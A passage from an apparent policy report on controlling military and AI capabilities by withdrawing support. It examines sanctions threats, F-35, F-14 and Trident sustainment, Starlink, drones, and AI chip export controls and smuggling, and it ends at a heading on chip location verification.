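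Reliability is the hardest of Kraakman's conditions for a cloud company to meet. The company can stop a customer from using its machines, but the customer may go to a competitor. A law that binds all the providers in a country would solve part of the problem, though the customer could still go abroad. Heim and colleagues therefore say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

Online copyright enforcement shows how gatekeepers can disappear. Early services for sharing music and films relied on central websites that courts could shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain writes that the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer versions often had no central service to shut down.

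The cost of detection depends on what the law requires cloud companies to find. Recording a customer's identity and total compute use should be fairly cheap, since the companies already collect much of this information. Judging what a model is for would require far more intrusive checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite banking as evidence that governments can enforce such duties, because the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to vet its customers properly. But the case also shows that the threat of large penalties did not stop a major bank from neglecting its checks.

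Large penalties can also make gatekeepers too cautious. A cloud company that risks a huge fine for serving one bad customer, but loses little by turning away a good one, may refuse whole countries or industries. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper duties make sense only if they prevent wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the wrongdoers and their companies directly, which is very hard to establish.

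Cloud companies are therefore reasonable gatekeepers for large training runs by customers who would otherwise be hard to identify or punish, if the law covers most of the providers those customers could use. The case is much weaker for small workloads, which are harder to recognise and easier to move.

### Threatening to withdraw and doing it

A controller may want to take a capability away, or may only want the user to behave differently. In the second case, a threat can be enough. Drezner (2003) explains in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather give in than suffer them has good reason to give in before they start. Researchers who study only the sanctions that governments imposed will therefore miss many of the successes.

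Drezner tested this on 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. Of these disputes, 69 percent ended without sanctions. The target made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of those, compared with 41.7 percent of the disputes in which sanctions went ahead.

| Subject of the dispute | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
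|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 92% | 53% |

These figures don't show that imposing sanctions makes a target less likely to concede, because the governments that hold out until sanctions begin are probably the most stubborn. Also, only seven cases involved imposed sanctions over labour standards, and the difference for trade barriers was not statistically significant.

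It is also unclear how far the results apply to military AI or advanced chips. Drezner argues that the same logic holds in security disputes, but he expects adversaries who foresee more conflict to concede less, because giving in now would weaken them in later disputes. A government that sees AI as central to its military power may therefore go without foreign chips for a long time rather than concede.

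Whether a threat to withdraw support works depends on how much the target would lose and how likely it thinks a cut-off is. Suppose the target would lose 100 if it were cut off and 30 if it complied. If it cares only about its expected loss, it will comply when it thinks the chance of being cut off for refusing is above 30 percent. The threat is more believable when the controller would lose little by carrying it out. In the trade model above, a complete break between China and Vietnam would reduce Vietnam's economic activity by more than a tenth and China's by 0.6 percent or less.

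Now suppose the target develops an alternative, so it would lose only 25 if the controller cut off its access. It will then refuse to comply even if it is certain the controller will carry out the threat.

Withdrawing support encourages the target to develop such an alternative. It confirms that the supply is unreliable and gives competing suppliers customers who have nowhere else to go. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes how export restrictions encourage stockpiling, domestic research, subsidies and eventually a separate supply chain. Countries that were not targeted can also conclude that the supply is unreliable.

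Threats have some of this effect too, because a threatened target can prepare. In the stock example, a target that responded to a threat by increasing its stock from 100 to 150 would last 6.6 years instead of 4.6. A target can't stockpile rented computing, but it can sign a contract with a second provider.

But a controller who never carries out a threat will eventually lose credibility. In many of Drezner's environmental cases, the target gave in within days of sanctions starting, once it realised the United States was not bluffing. The controller therefore has to act often enough for others to believe its threats, but not so often that they all pay for alternatives.

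Clayton and colleagues find that a powerful country can gain from binding itself to use less coercion, for example through an international organisation, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud company or a chip exporter. If it cuts customers off only on narrow grounds published in advance, and lets them appeal, honest customers have less reason to pay for a second supplier. Secret threats don't offer that reassurance, but Drezner notes that both sides in security disputes often prefer to keep threats secret. The target wants to hide that it gave in, and the controller wants to preserve its victory or hide that it backed down.

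## Military sustainment: parts, data and connectivity

Governments have been cutting off military supplies to one another for decades, so there is a longer record of what happens when support stops for weapons than for AI. Militaries call this support sustainment, meaning the supply, maintenance and services that keep forces and equipment usable. A country can own a fighter aircraft and still need another country's parts, repairs and data to fight with it.

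### Four kinds of support for one aircraft

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. More than 1,100 were in service with 16 armed forces by March 2025, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). Its software combines readings from several sensors to identify targets, so the aircraft needs fresh data as well as spare parts.

The countries that fly the F-35 share most of their sources of spare parts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the arrangement in *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). In 2012 the programme decided that the US government would own every part not installed on an aircraft. An allied air force may therefore hold spares that belong to the United States.

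Depots are workshops for repairs that an air base can't do. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, have kept key rights to the F-35's technical data, which limits the work anyone else can do. Many electronic components are sealed for export-control reasons, so operators have to send them to designated facilities for maintenance, as TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains.

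Mechanics use a computer network to track maintenance and supplies, and crews use the same network to plan missions and load the plans onto the aircraft. The Pentagon is gradually replacing the original network, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN).

The plans include mission data files, which describe the radars and anti-aircraft missiles a pilot may meet. The aircraft uses them to recognise threats and find the route where the enemy is least likely to detect it. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by The Aviationist, says that updates are "rapid and frequent" in a conflict and that a 90-person team at Eglin Air Force Base in the United States manages them. Britain asked for its own laboratory to do this work, and according to Sweetman the United States definitively refused in 2009. The Italian Air Force has produced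 its own file, but US policy bars foreign operators from independent test operations outside the continental United States.

### What would fail first

Nobody has cut off a working F-35 fleet, so the order in which things would fail is a matter of inference.

| Support withheld | What the operator loses first | What delays the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mission data files | Recognition of new or altered threats | Old files stay useful until the enemy changes its equipment or tactics |
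| ALIS or ODIN | Integrated mission planning and maintenance records | Pilots can still fly, and mechanics can work with much more difficulty |
| Spare parts | Any aircraft waiting for a part that is out of stock | Stocks, and parts taken from other aircraft |
| Depot repair | Replacements for sealed components that break | Working spares already in the country |

In wartime, a lack of current data would probably cause problems before a lack of parts. An enemy can make a data file outdated in days by moving its missile batteries or changing its radar signals, while a well-stocked air base might not run short of parts for weeks or months. In peacetime the order could be reversed, because an old file does little harm on a training flight but a broken part still grounds the aircraft.

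TWZ expects any fleet without US support to become unusable quickly, and the aircraft that still fly to be far less capable. The Aviationist says the aircraft could still fly without the network or new spares. Both could be right, because an aircraft that can take off may still be unfit to enter defended airspace.

### The "kill switch" and Israel's exception

In March 2025, after the United States cut off aid to Ukraine, a rumour spread in Europe that the Pentagon could disable allied F-35s remotely. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics. The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon office that runs the programme, said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch", according to an article on Lockheed Martin's website.

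These parties had all bought, sold or managed the aircraft, so they had reasons to reassure the public. But nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and TWZ argues that the United States doesn't need one because it could stop supporting the jets. The Swiss ministry also said that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. That may be true as far as permission goes, but the same statement conceded that complete independence from foreign manufacturers was neither realistic nor affordable.

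Israel has gone furthest towards independence. TWZ reports that it is the only operator to have negotiated the right to fly outside the ALIS/ODIN network, install its own software and carry out depot-level maintenance by itself. It still needs parts from abroad, although it seems to have additional ways of getting them. It also helps pay for the US facility that programs mission data for foreign customers. After a cut-off, Israel could probably keep its jets flying longer than other operators could, but not indefinitely.

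Turkey is the only country the United States has removed from the programme. It did so in 2019, with support from other partners, because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey couldn't take delivery of aircraft it had already paid for, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain. The United States refused to supply new aircraft rather than cutting off support for a fleet in service, so the case offers little evidence of how long such a fleet would last. Turkey responded by pressing ahead with its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024.

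### What the American readiness figures measure

Even the United States, which controls most of the support chain, struggles to keep its F-35s working. GAO reports that the mission-capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can perform at least one of its missions, fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. The share of time it could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent.

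Over the same period the US fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. If the mission-capable rates applied to every aircraft, about 300 would have been usable at any time in 2021 and about 350 in 2025. The United States would have gained roughly 50 usable aircraft from 350 new ones. (This is only a rough guide, because GAO's rates leave out aircraft that are not in the hands of F-35 units.)

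The programme office blames years of buying aircraft without enough spare parts or repair capacity. It had underestimated how many parts the fleet would need, and mechanics often waited until a part ran out before ordering more. Corrosion and the number of different F-35 configurations made the work harder. GAO also points to heavy reliance on contractors. For example, military mechanics lack the technical data to repair some corrosion without a contractor's help.

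A shortage of a few parts can ground many aircraft. Lockheed Martin found in 2025 that its suppliers had enough capacity to meet demand for 95 percent of F-35 parts, but that 48 parts had a supply gap. GAO had earlier found that some of these, including the cockpit canopy, were among the main reasons aircraft couldn't fly. Someone who wanted to ground a fleet might therefore need to withhold only a small share of its supplies.

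These figures show how much the F-35 depends on sustainment, but they don't measure the effect of a deliberate cut-off. Nobody was trying to ground the American fleet, and money, parts and repairs kept coming, though too slowly. Delayed software also caused part of the fall in 2025, because the military accepted new aircraft that weren't ready for missions without it. A cut-off could do more damage than the shortages did, but the figures don't show how much more or how fast.

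They also show that the Pentagon has no complete record of how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are. That would make it hard for the US government to predict how long an ally's fleet could keep flying on the parts it has in stock.

### Iran's F-14s: a long decline

Iran's F-14s provide the best evidence of what a cut-off in support does over time. Iran received 79 of these American fighters in the 1970s, along with ten years' worth of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the 1979 revolution, American technicians left and the United States imposed sanctions.

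In May 1980 the Central Intelligence Agency wrongly predicted in *Iran* (1980) that few if any of Iran's F-14s would be airworthy after the end of that year. In *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), the agency estimated from aerial and satellite images that 14 to 20 could still fly at the end of 1983. Tom Cooper, an Austrian military aviation analyst, told NPR that about 10 were still operational at the start of the 2026 war with Israel and the United States.

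One reason for the mistake is that the spare-parts shortage was only one of Iran's problems in 1980. The new government had also purged pilots and drastically cut training. After Iraq invaded that September, Iran brought back some of the purged pilots to teach new ones, and the air force began to treat the F-14s as essential.

Iran also kept some aircraft flying by stripping parts from others, a practice called cannibalisation. CIA analysts were surprised to see a slight rise in the number of working Iranian military aircraft in the second half of 1983, and guessed that Iran had become better at cannibalisation or was flying aircraft with some systems broken. The count of flyable aircraft therefore overstates what the fleet could do. Iran fired almost all of its Phoenix missiles, the F-14's main long-range weapon, during the war with Iraq, and its engineers adapted an American ground-launched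 missile as a substitute.

Smuggling also helped Iran get parts. In 1985 the US authorities arrested eight people in an investigation into F-14 parts stolen from an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon later became an accidental source of parts. GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) found that public buyers had bought about 1,400 items usable on F-14s in February 2007 because officials hadn't properly updated the list of restricted goods. GAO didn't trace those items to Iran, but federal investigators had already told the Associated Press that foreign buyers were reselling surplus F-14 parts to Iran, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran Receives Smuggled Surplus F-14 Parts*. The Pentagon eventually had its retired F-14s cut to pieces to keep their parts from Iran.

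By a rough calculation, Iran needed very little leakage. The Space Review cites a CIA figure of 40 percent readiness in September 1980, or about 30 of Iran's 76 aircraft. If that number fell to 17, the midpoint of the CIA's later estimate, by the end of 1983, Iran was losing about 16 percent of its ready aircraft a year. At that rate, with no new parts, it would have been down to its last aircraft by about 2000. In the stock model described earlier, less than two aircraft's worth of parts a year would keep ten flying indefinitely. Iran probably needed even less, because the loss rate includes aircraft that Iraq shot down during the war.

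The embargo shrank and weakened the fleet, but too slowly to keep the F-14s out of the war with Iraq. By some estimates, they shot down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft.

### Trident: an independent decision with dependent support

Britain decides for itself whether to fire its nuclear weapons, but relies on foreign maintenance. Its four Vanguard-class submarines carry American-built Trident missiles. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, and the order travels through British equipment with British codes, according to the UK government's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006). The missile doesn't use GPS, the American satellite navigation system, so the United States couldn't send it off course by switching GPS off.

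Lockheed Martin maintains Britain's Trident missiles, which have to go back to the United States every few years. Britain also buys the aeroshells for its warheads from the United States, as Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) explains. The British and American navies draw their missiles from a common pool, according to UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent*.

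Estimates differ on how long the force would last without American help. In 2014 the journalist Richard Norton-Taylor, writing about a report by a cross-party group of British politicians and experts, put it at "months at best", according to BASIC's *UK's nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US*. The missile maintenance schedule suggests a longer period, because a missile that has just been serviced shouldn't need to go back for several years. But other parts of the system could fail sooner, and outsiders can't check the state of the stocks. On either estimate, the force could still launch a missile the day after support was cut off.

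Britain has agreed to a very different arrangement for the F-35As it plans to buy. According to Bowen's *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, these aircraft will be able to carry American B61-12 nuclear bombs, but the bombs will stay in US custody until Washington releases them. Washington could refuse to release them during a crisis without changing anything else about the aircraft. With Trident, it could only threaten to let the force decay, which might influence British policy over several years but would be of little use in an emergency.

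### Intelligence and Starlink: effects within hours

Ukraine experienced a much faster kind of withdrawal in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week and suspended its access to a US government service that distributes commercial satellite images. Ukrainian soldiers could still fire the weapons they had, but they received less information about targets and incoming attacks. Intelligence of this kind is almost impossible to stockpile, since the location of a mobile missile launcher may be useless a few hours later.

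The effect of the intelligence pause on the fighting is hard to measure. Ukrainian troops lost ground in Russia's Kursk region during the pause, but they had been under heavy pressure before it began. Ukraine also had its own drones and some help from European allies. The United States resumed sharing after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire, which suggests that the pause worked as pressure. But the United States had also stopped military aid, so the agreement can't be attributed to the intelligence pause alone.

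Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives its operator more precise control. Each terminal has to connect to SpaceX's network, so the company can refuse service to a single terminal or to a whole area. In 2022 SpaceX declined a Ukrainian request to enable coverage around Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet.

Russian forces later used smuggled Starlink terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a register of approved terminals, and many of the Russian ones stopped working while registered Ukrainian ones stayed online. Unlike smuggled F-14 parts, the terminals needed SpaceX's cooperation every time they connected. But Russia had been using them for about two years before the register, so the power to cut off a user isn't enough if the operator can't identify the user.

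### How buyers protect themselves

Buyers can hold larger stocks, find other suppliers or learn to do their own repairs. The Pentagon is trying the first option with the F-35. The F-35 programme office wants to spend $7.3 billion on additional parts and repair materials by 2031, as part of a plan to raise the mission-capable rate to 80 percent. It also wants to move parts purchasing to a fund that can order parts before the military services do and keep rarely needed items in stock. Stockpiling does not work for mission data, however, because the data goes out of date.

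Alternative suppliers of advanced weapons are hard to find. In March 2025 Portugal's defence minister questioned whether the United States would remain a reliable source of maintenance and parts, and Canada said it was evaluating alternatives to the F-35. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, said Germany might consider cancelling its order if the United States restricted German jets as it had Ukraine's F-16s. But Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI estimated that building a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment. He also pointed out that a country relying on American satellites, targeting and munitions would have bigger problems than its F-35 data.

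Replacing Trident would be harder still. Chatham House says a British-built missile would be slow and expensive to develop. A French missile might be quicker if it could work in British submarines, but it would make Britain depend on France. In March 2026 a British parliamentary committee nonetheless urged the government to plan for a less dependent relationship with the United States, according to The National's *Live updates* (2026).

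These doubts are costly for the United States as well. About two-thirds of European defence purchases go to American suppliers, and President Macron has proposed offering France's Rafale to countries that now buy the F-35. If the United States cut off one ally, it could therefore lose sales to many others.

The American military wants more freedom from its own suppliers too. The right to repair is an owner's right to fix equipment, with access to the manuals, tools and parts needed. GAO has warned since 2014 that the F-35 programme lacks technical data, and that a government that doesn't secure data rights early may be unable to afford them later. Some projects to improve maintenance never started because the data cost too much or negotiations with vendors took too long. Officials told GAO that Lockheed Martin has a lot of leverage in contract talks. Between 2020 and 2023 the programme paid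 the company more than $114 million in performance incentives, although readiness and supply rates had generally stagnated or worsened.

In April 2025 the secretary of defense told the Army to seek right-to-repair terms in its contracts. Both houses of Congress considered broader requirements but left them out of the defense act they passed that December. A right to repair would help mechanics with jobs like corrosion repair, but it wouldn't help them get a canopy that no factory has the capacity to make. It would also weaken suppliers' control over equipment they have sold, including any control that a government hoped to use for oversight. The United States might therefore want the right for its own forces but be reluctant to give it to foreign buyers. AI vendors have similar leverage when only they can update a model.

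### Cheap drones

The more complicated a machine is, the more its owner tends to depend on whoever made it. Speaking in 2021, Beaumont, in *Sustaining Machines*, gave the example of the M1A1 Abrams tank, which the US Army had introduced about forty years earlier. It was simple to operate but too difficult for the Army to repair without the manufacturer. He expected autonomous weapons to bring similar problems. He thought disposable military robots were still unrealistic for almost all purposes, though he expected costs to fall.

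The war in Ukraine has since made disposable drones normal. Soldiers on both sides fly small attack drones that cost a few hundred dollars and explode on their targets. These drones fly once and need no depot maintenance, so control over repairs is almost worthless. Armies that use them depend instead on a steady supply of new drones and components.

In principle, an army that uses up its equipment this quickly should be easier to stop by cutting off its supplies. Suppose it loses 3,000 drones a day and has parts for 90,000 more. If all supplies stop, it will run out in 30 days. If smugglers and other sellers provide 1,500 sets of parts a day, it will last 60 days and can then continue at half its former rate. Iran could keep ten F-14s flying with a small supply of parts, but a supply that small would make little difference to this army.

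In practice, stopping the supply is much harder, because small drones use motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards that also go into civilian products and that traders can resell across several borders. China makes most of the world's small-drone components, so it is best placed to restrict them. It introduced export controls on some drones and parts in 2023, but Russia and Ukraine both went on to build far more drones than before. Beaumont warned that depending on foreign components could become a strategic risk, and expected electronics to become a measure of a country's resilience, alongside ammunition and fuel.

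Connectivity also provides no control over a drone that finds its own target with onboard software. Its developers may still have to update the software when the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys, but they can do this before the drone leaves the workshop. An army with its own programmers may not need a foreign supplier for these updates.

### Applying the five tests

| Case | Coverage | Time to effect | Selectivity | Substitution | Accountability |
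|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied F-35s | Very high, lower for Israel | Possibly days for threat data in war, longer for parts | One country, but all its missions | About a decade for Britain | US government, under agreements with partners |
| Iran's F-14s | High, with persistent leakage | Years to decades | The whole fleet | Cannibalised, copied and smuggled parts | US government, with no appeal for Iran |
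| Trident | High for missiles and their maintenance | Disputed, months to years | The whole force, not a single launch | Slow and expensive | US government, under a treaty with Britain |
| US intelligence for Ukraine | High for some kinds | Hours to days | One country or type of information | Partial, from allies and Ukraine's own sources | US president |
| Starlink | Complete for its own terminals | Almost immediate | One terminal or area | Other links, often slower or less portable | SpaceX, partly with Ukraine |
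| Cheap drones | Low | Weeks, if supplies really stop | Poor, because civilians use the same parts | Many sellers | Exporting governments and companies |

Support controls are most useful here against allies and customers who need something new from the supplier every day. They are much weaker against an enemy with large stocks, skilled mechanics and time to find smugglers. The type of equipment matters as much as the type of user. Russian units lost their Starlink connections at once, but Russia's army can still buy drone motors through traders.

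None of these controls provides a way to judge individual attacks. A government that objected to one bombing campaign couldn't withhold F-35 parts from that campaign alone, because the same aircraft might also be defending the buyer's cities. Starlink comes closest because SpaceX can refuse coverage in the area of a planned attack, but SpaceX then has to decide which military operations to support, as it did with Sevastopol.

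Allies have only limited protection against arbitrary withdrawal of support. The agreement covering Trident's maintenance has no end date and is hard to terminate, but Chatham House warns that the United States could ignore it or threaten to do so. Ukraine had no comparable agreement when the United States stopped sharing intelligence, and no court or independent body could have ordered Washington to resume.

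## Chip supply: manufacturing, export licences and tracking

An AI chip can work for years without any contact with the company that made it. A government that wants to decide who uses the chip therefore has most of its power before the sale, as the United States had with Iran's F-14s. Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The United States also restricts sales of the machines China would need to make such chips itself. Congress is considering controls on the repair of those machines and a requirement that exporters track chips after they leave the country.

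### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit patterns of chips on a silicon disc. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print coarser patterns, so a factory using them for fine detail has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. A packaging plant then joins the finished processors to high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but other companies make them. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into computers and sell them to cloud companies and other buyers, often through distributors.

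| Step | Leading suppliers | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, all EUV machines | DUV machines, and probably no advanced machine of its own until after 2030 |
| Processor manufacturing | Mainly TSMC; Taiwan has about 92 percent of the most advanced production | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT, about two generations behind |
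| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90 percent | Domestic firms |
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 86 percent of accelerators | Huawei, with under 4 percent of Nvidia's output in computing power |
| Servers | Many firms, including Supermicro and Dell | Inspur and others |
| Ownership | Five US technology companies, about 71 percent of AI computing power | About 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 |

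The suppliers' shares come from the supply-chain paper *Artificial Intelligence*, and most of the Chinese column comes from Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. The ownership figures are from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Nvidia's position is weaker than the 86 percent figure suggests, because Google has its own chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were about 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of what Nvidia produces in an average quarter. But TSMC makes the processors for both, so a control at TSMC's factories would cover both companies' chips.

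Even TSMC has supplied a customer it should not have. Epoch AI notes that a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Control gets harder further along the supply chain, where a finished server may pass through several distributors in different countries.

### Servicing the machines China already has

China's chipmakers already own DUV lithography machines from ASML, so a ban on new sales limits how fast their factories can grow but leaves existing production intact. Like an F-35, a lithography machine needs spare parts, adjustments and engineers who know it well, so refusing to service the machines can reduce existing production.

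The stock model described earlier illustrates the difference. Suppose a factory has 100 machines and needs 60 of them to maintain its output of AI chips. If it loses 5 percent of its machines a year with ASML's help, it will have enough for about ten years. If it loses 25 percent a year without that help, it will have enough for about two. These loss rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on how many parts Chinese factories have stored and how much of the work their own engineers can do, which the CIA badly underestimated in Iran's case. AI companies would feel the effect some time after the factory's output fell.

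In early December 2026, a ban on servicing was still a proposal. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill targets immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, and covers support for equipment ASML has already delivered (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). Allied governments would get 150 days to align their own export controls. Their cooperation matters because the Japanese company Nikon also makes DUV machines.

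The Dutch government is resisting the bill. On 5 December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass it by the end of the year. Three days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that it might be delayed until 2027.

### How an export licence works

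The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses chip exports. An exporter first checks whether a chip falls into a controlled category, as Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350X do. It then checks where the chip is going, who will use it and which company ultimately owns that user. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer can't avoid them by shipping straight to a buyer in Asia.

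The ownership test, which dates from November 2023, stops a Chinese company from buying chips simply by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. Its status became uncertain in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls that the previous administration had completed that January. Because the rule had moved some older licence requirements to a different part of the regulations, exporters began to ask whether those requirements had lapsed too.

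BIS responded with guidance on 31 May 2026, two days after an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. The guidance confirmed that exporters need a licence whenever the user's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed, but Bloomberg found that some officials privately disagreed. The administration was also arguing about whether companies had used the gap to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The guidance came too late to recover any chips already shipped.

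### Where licensing fails

A licence requirement only works if the seller knows who the real buyer is. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that chip designers often don't sell directly to users. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and someone could divert it at each sale. Smugglers typically use a shell company in a country that can buy chips legally, and hide the final destination with false paperwork.

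US investigators are looking into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) cites press reports that it imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. According to a New York Times account relayed by the Council on Foreign Relations, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on Chinese-owned buyers. It had no customers and very little money at the time. Its suppliers shipped to it without a licence because it was nominally Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

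Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, was reportedly one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because the export rules don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. The government has since closed another gap with a November 2026 rule that requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries and restricts China's use of rented chips.

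BIS can also misjudge the applications it does review. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, summarises a New York Times investigation into one approval of H200 chips, which Washington decided in December 2025 to allow into China. The buyer's Beijing office appeared vacant, and its owners had links to a fund on the Commerce Department's own blacklist.

Two federal prosecutions show the scale of alleged chip smuggling. In March 2026 the authorities arrested a co-founder of Supermicro and two colleagues, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors accuse them of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly forwarded at least $510 million worth to China (Dennis, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, 2026). In the other case, in Houston, the Justice Department says a network smuggled at least $160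 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Hao Global, the company at the centre of the network, had almost no assets, so a fine was little threat to it, though its owner could still go to prison.

### How many chips reached China

Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure appears to come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90 percent confidence interval from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. The median amounts to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of the AI computing power in China.

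Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first method started with about 157,000 chips reported in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI lowered that number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. The medians were about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

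The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI's central assumption was about a quarter, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged smuggling really took place, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI based its central value partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

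The list of known cases is also uncertain, because Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of its computing power, and the claims about both were unproven when Epoch AI published in April 2026. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, and Nvidia counted roughly 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The list's figure for Megaspeed is the difference, but the missing processors could be somewhere other than China.

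Other evidence makes smuggling on this scale plausible. The think tank CNAS (2025) had already estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, using sources that included 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Customs agencies sometimes classify goods differently, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

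At its 2026 rate, Nvidia produces 660,000 H100-equivalents in about ten days, so smuggling on this scale doesn't bring China close to the United States. It is still a lot for a single company, and Epoch AI compares it to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the end of 2025. The controls could therefore hold back China's AI industry as a whole and still fail to stop one well-funded laboratory.

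### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The company had also dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales", according to the think tank FDD (2026). But on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

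Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he didn't give a number. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees the case as a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

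Huang is right that Nvidia can't follow every chip through three resales on its own, but it could have checked a cloud company with no customers more carefully before certifying it. Like Kraakman's gatekeepers, Nvidia has little commercial reason to ask questions, because it earns as much from a chip that ends up in China as from one that stays in Singapore.

### Checking a chip's location by timing

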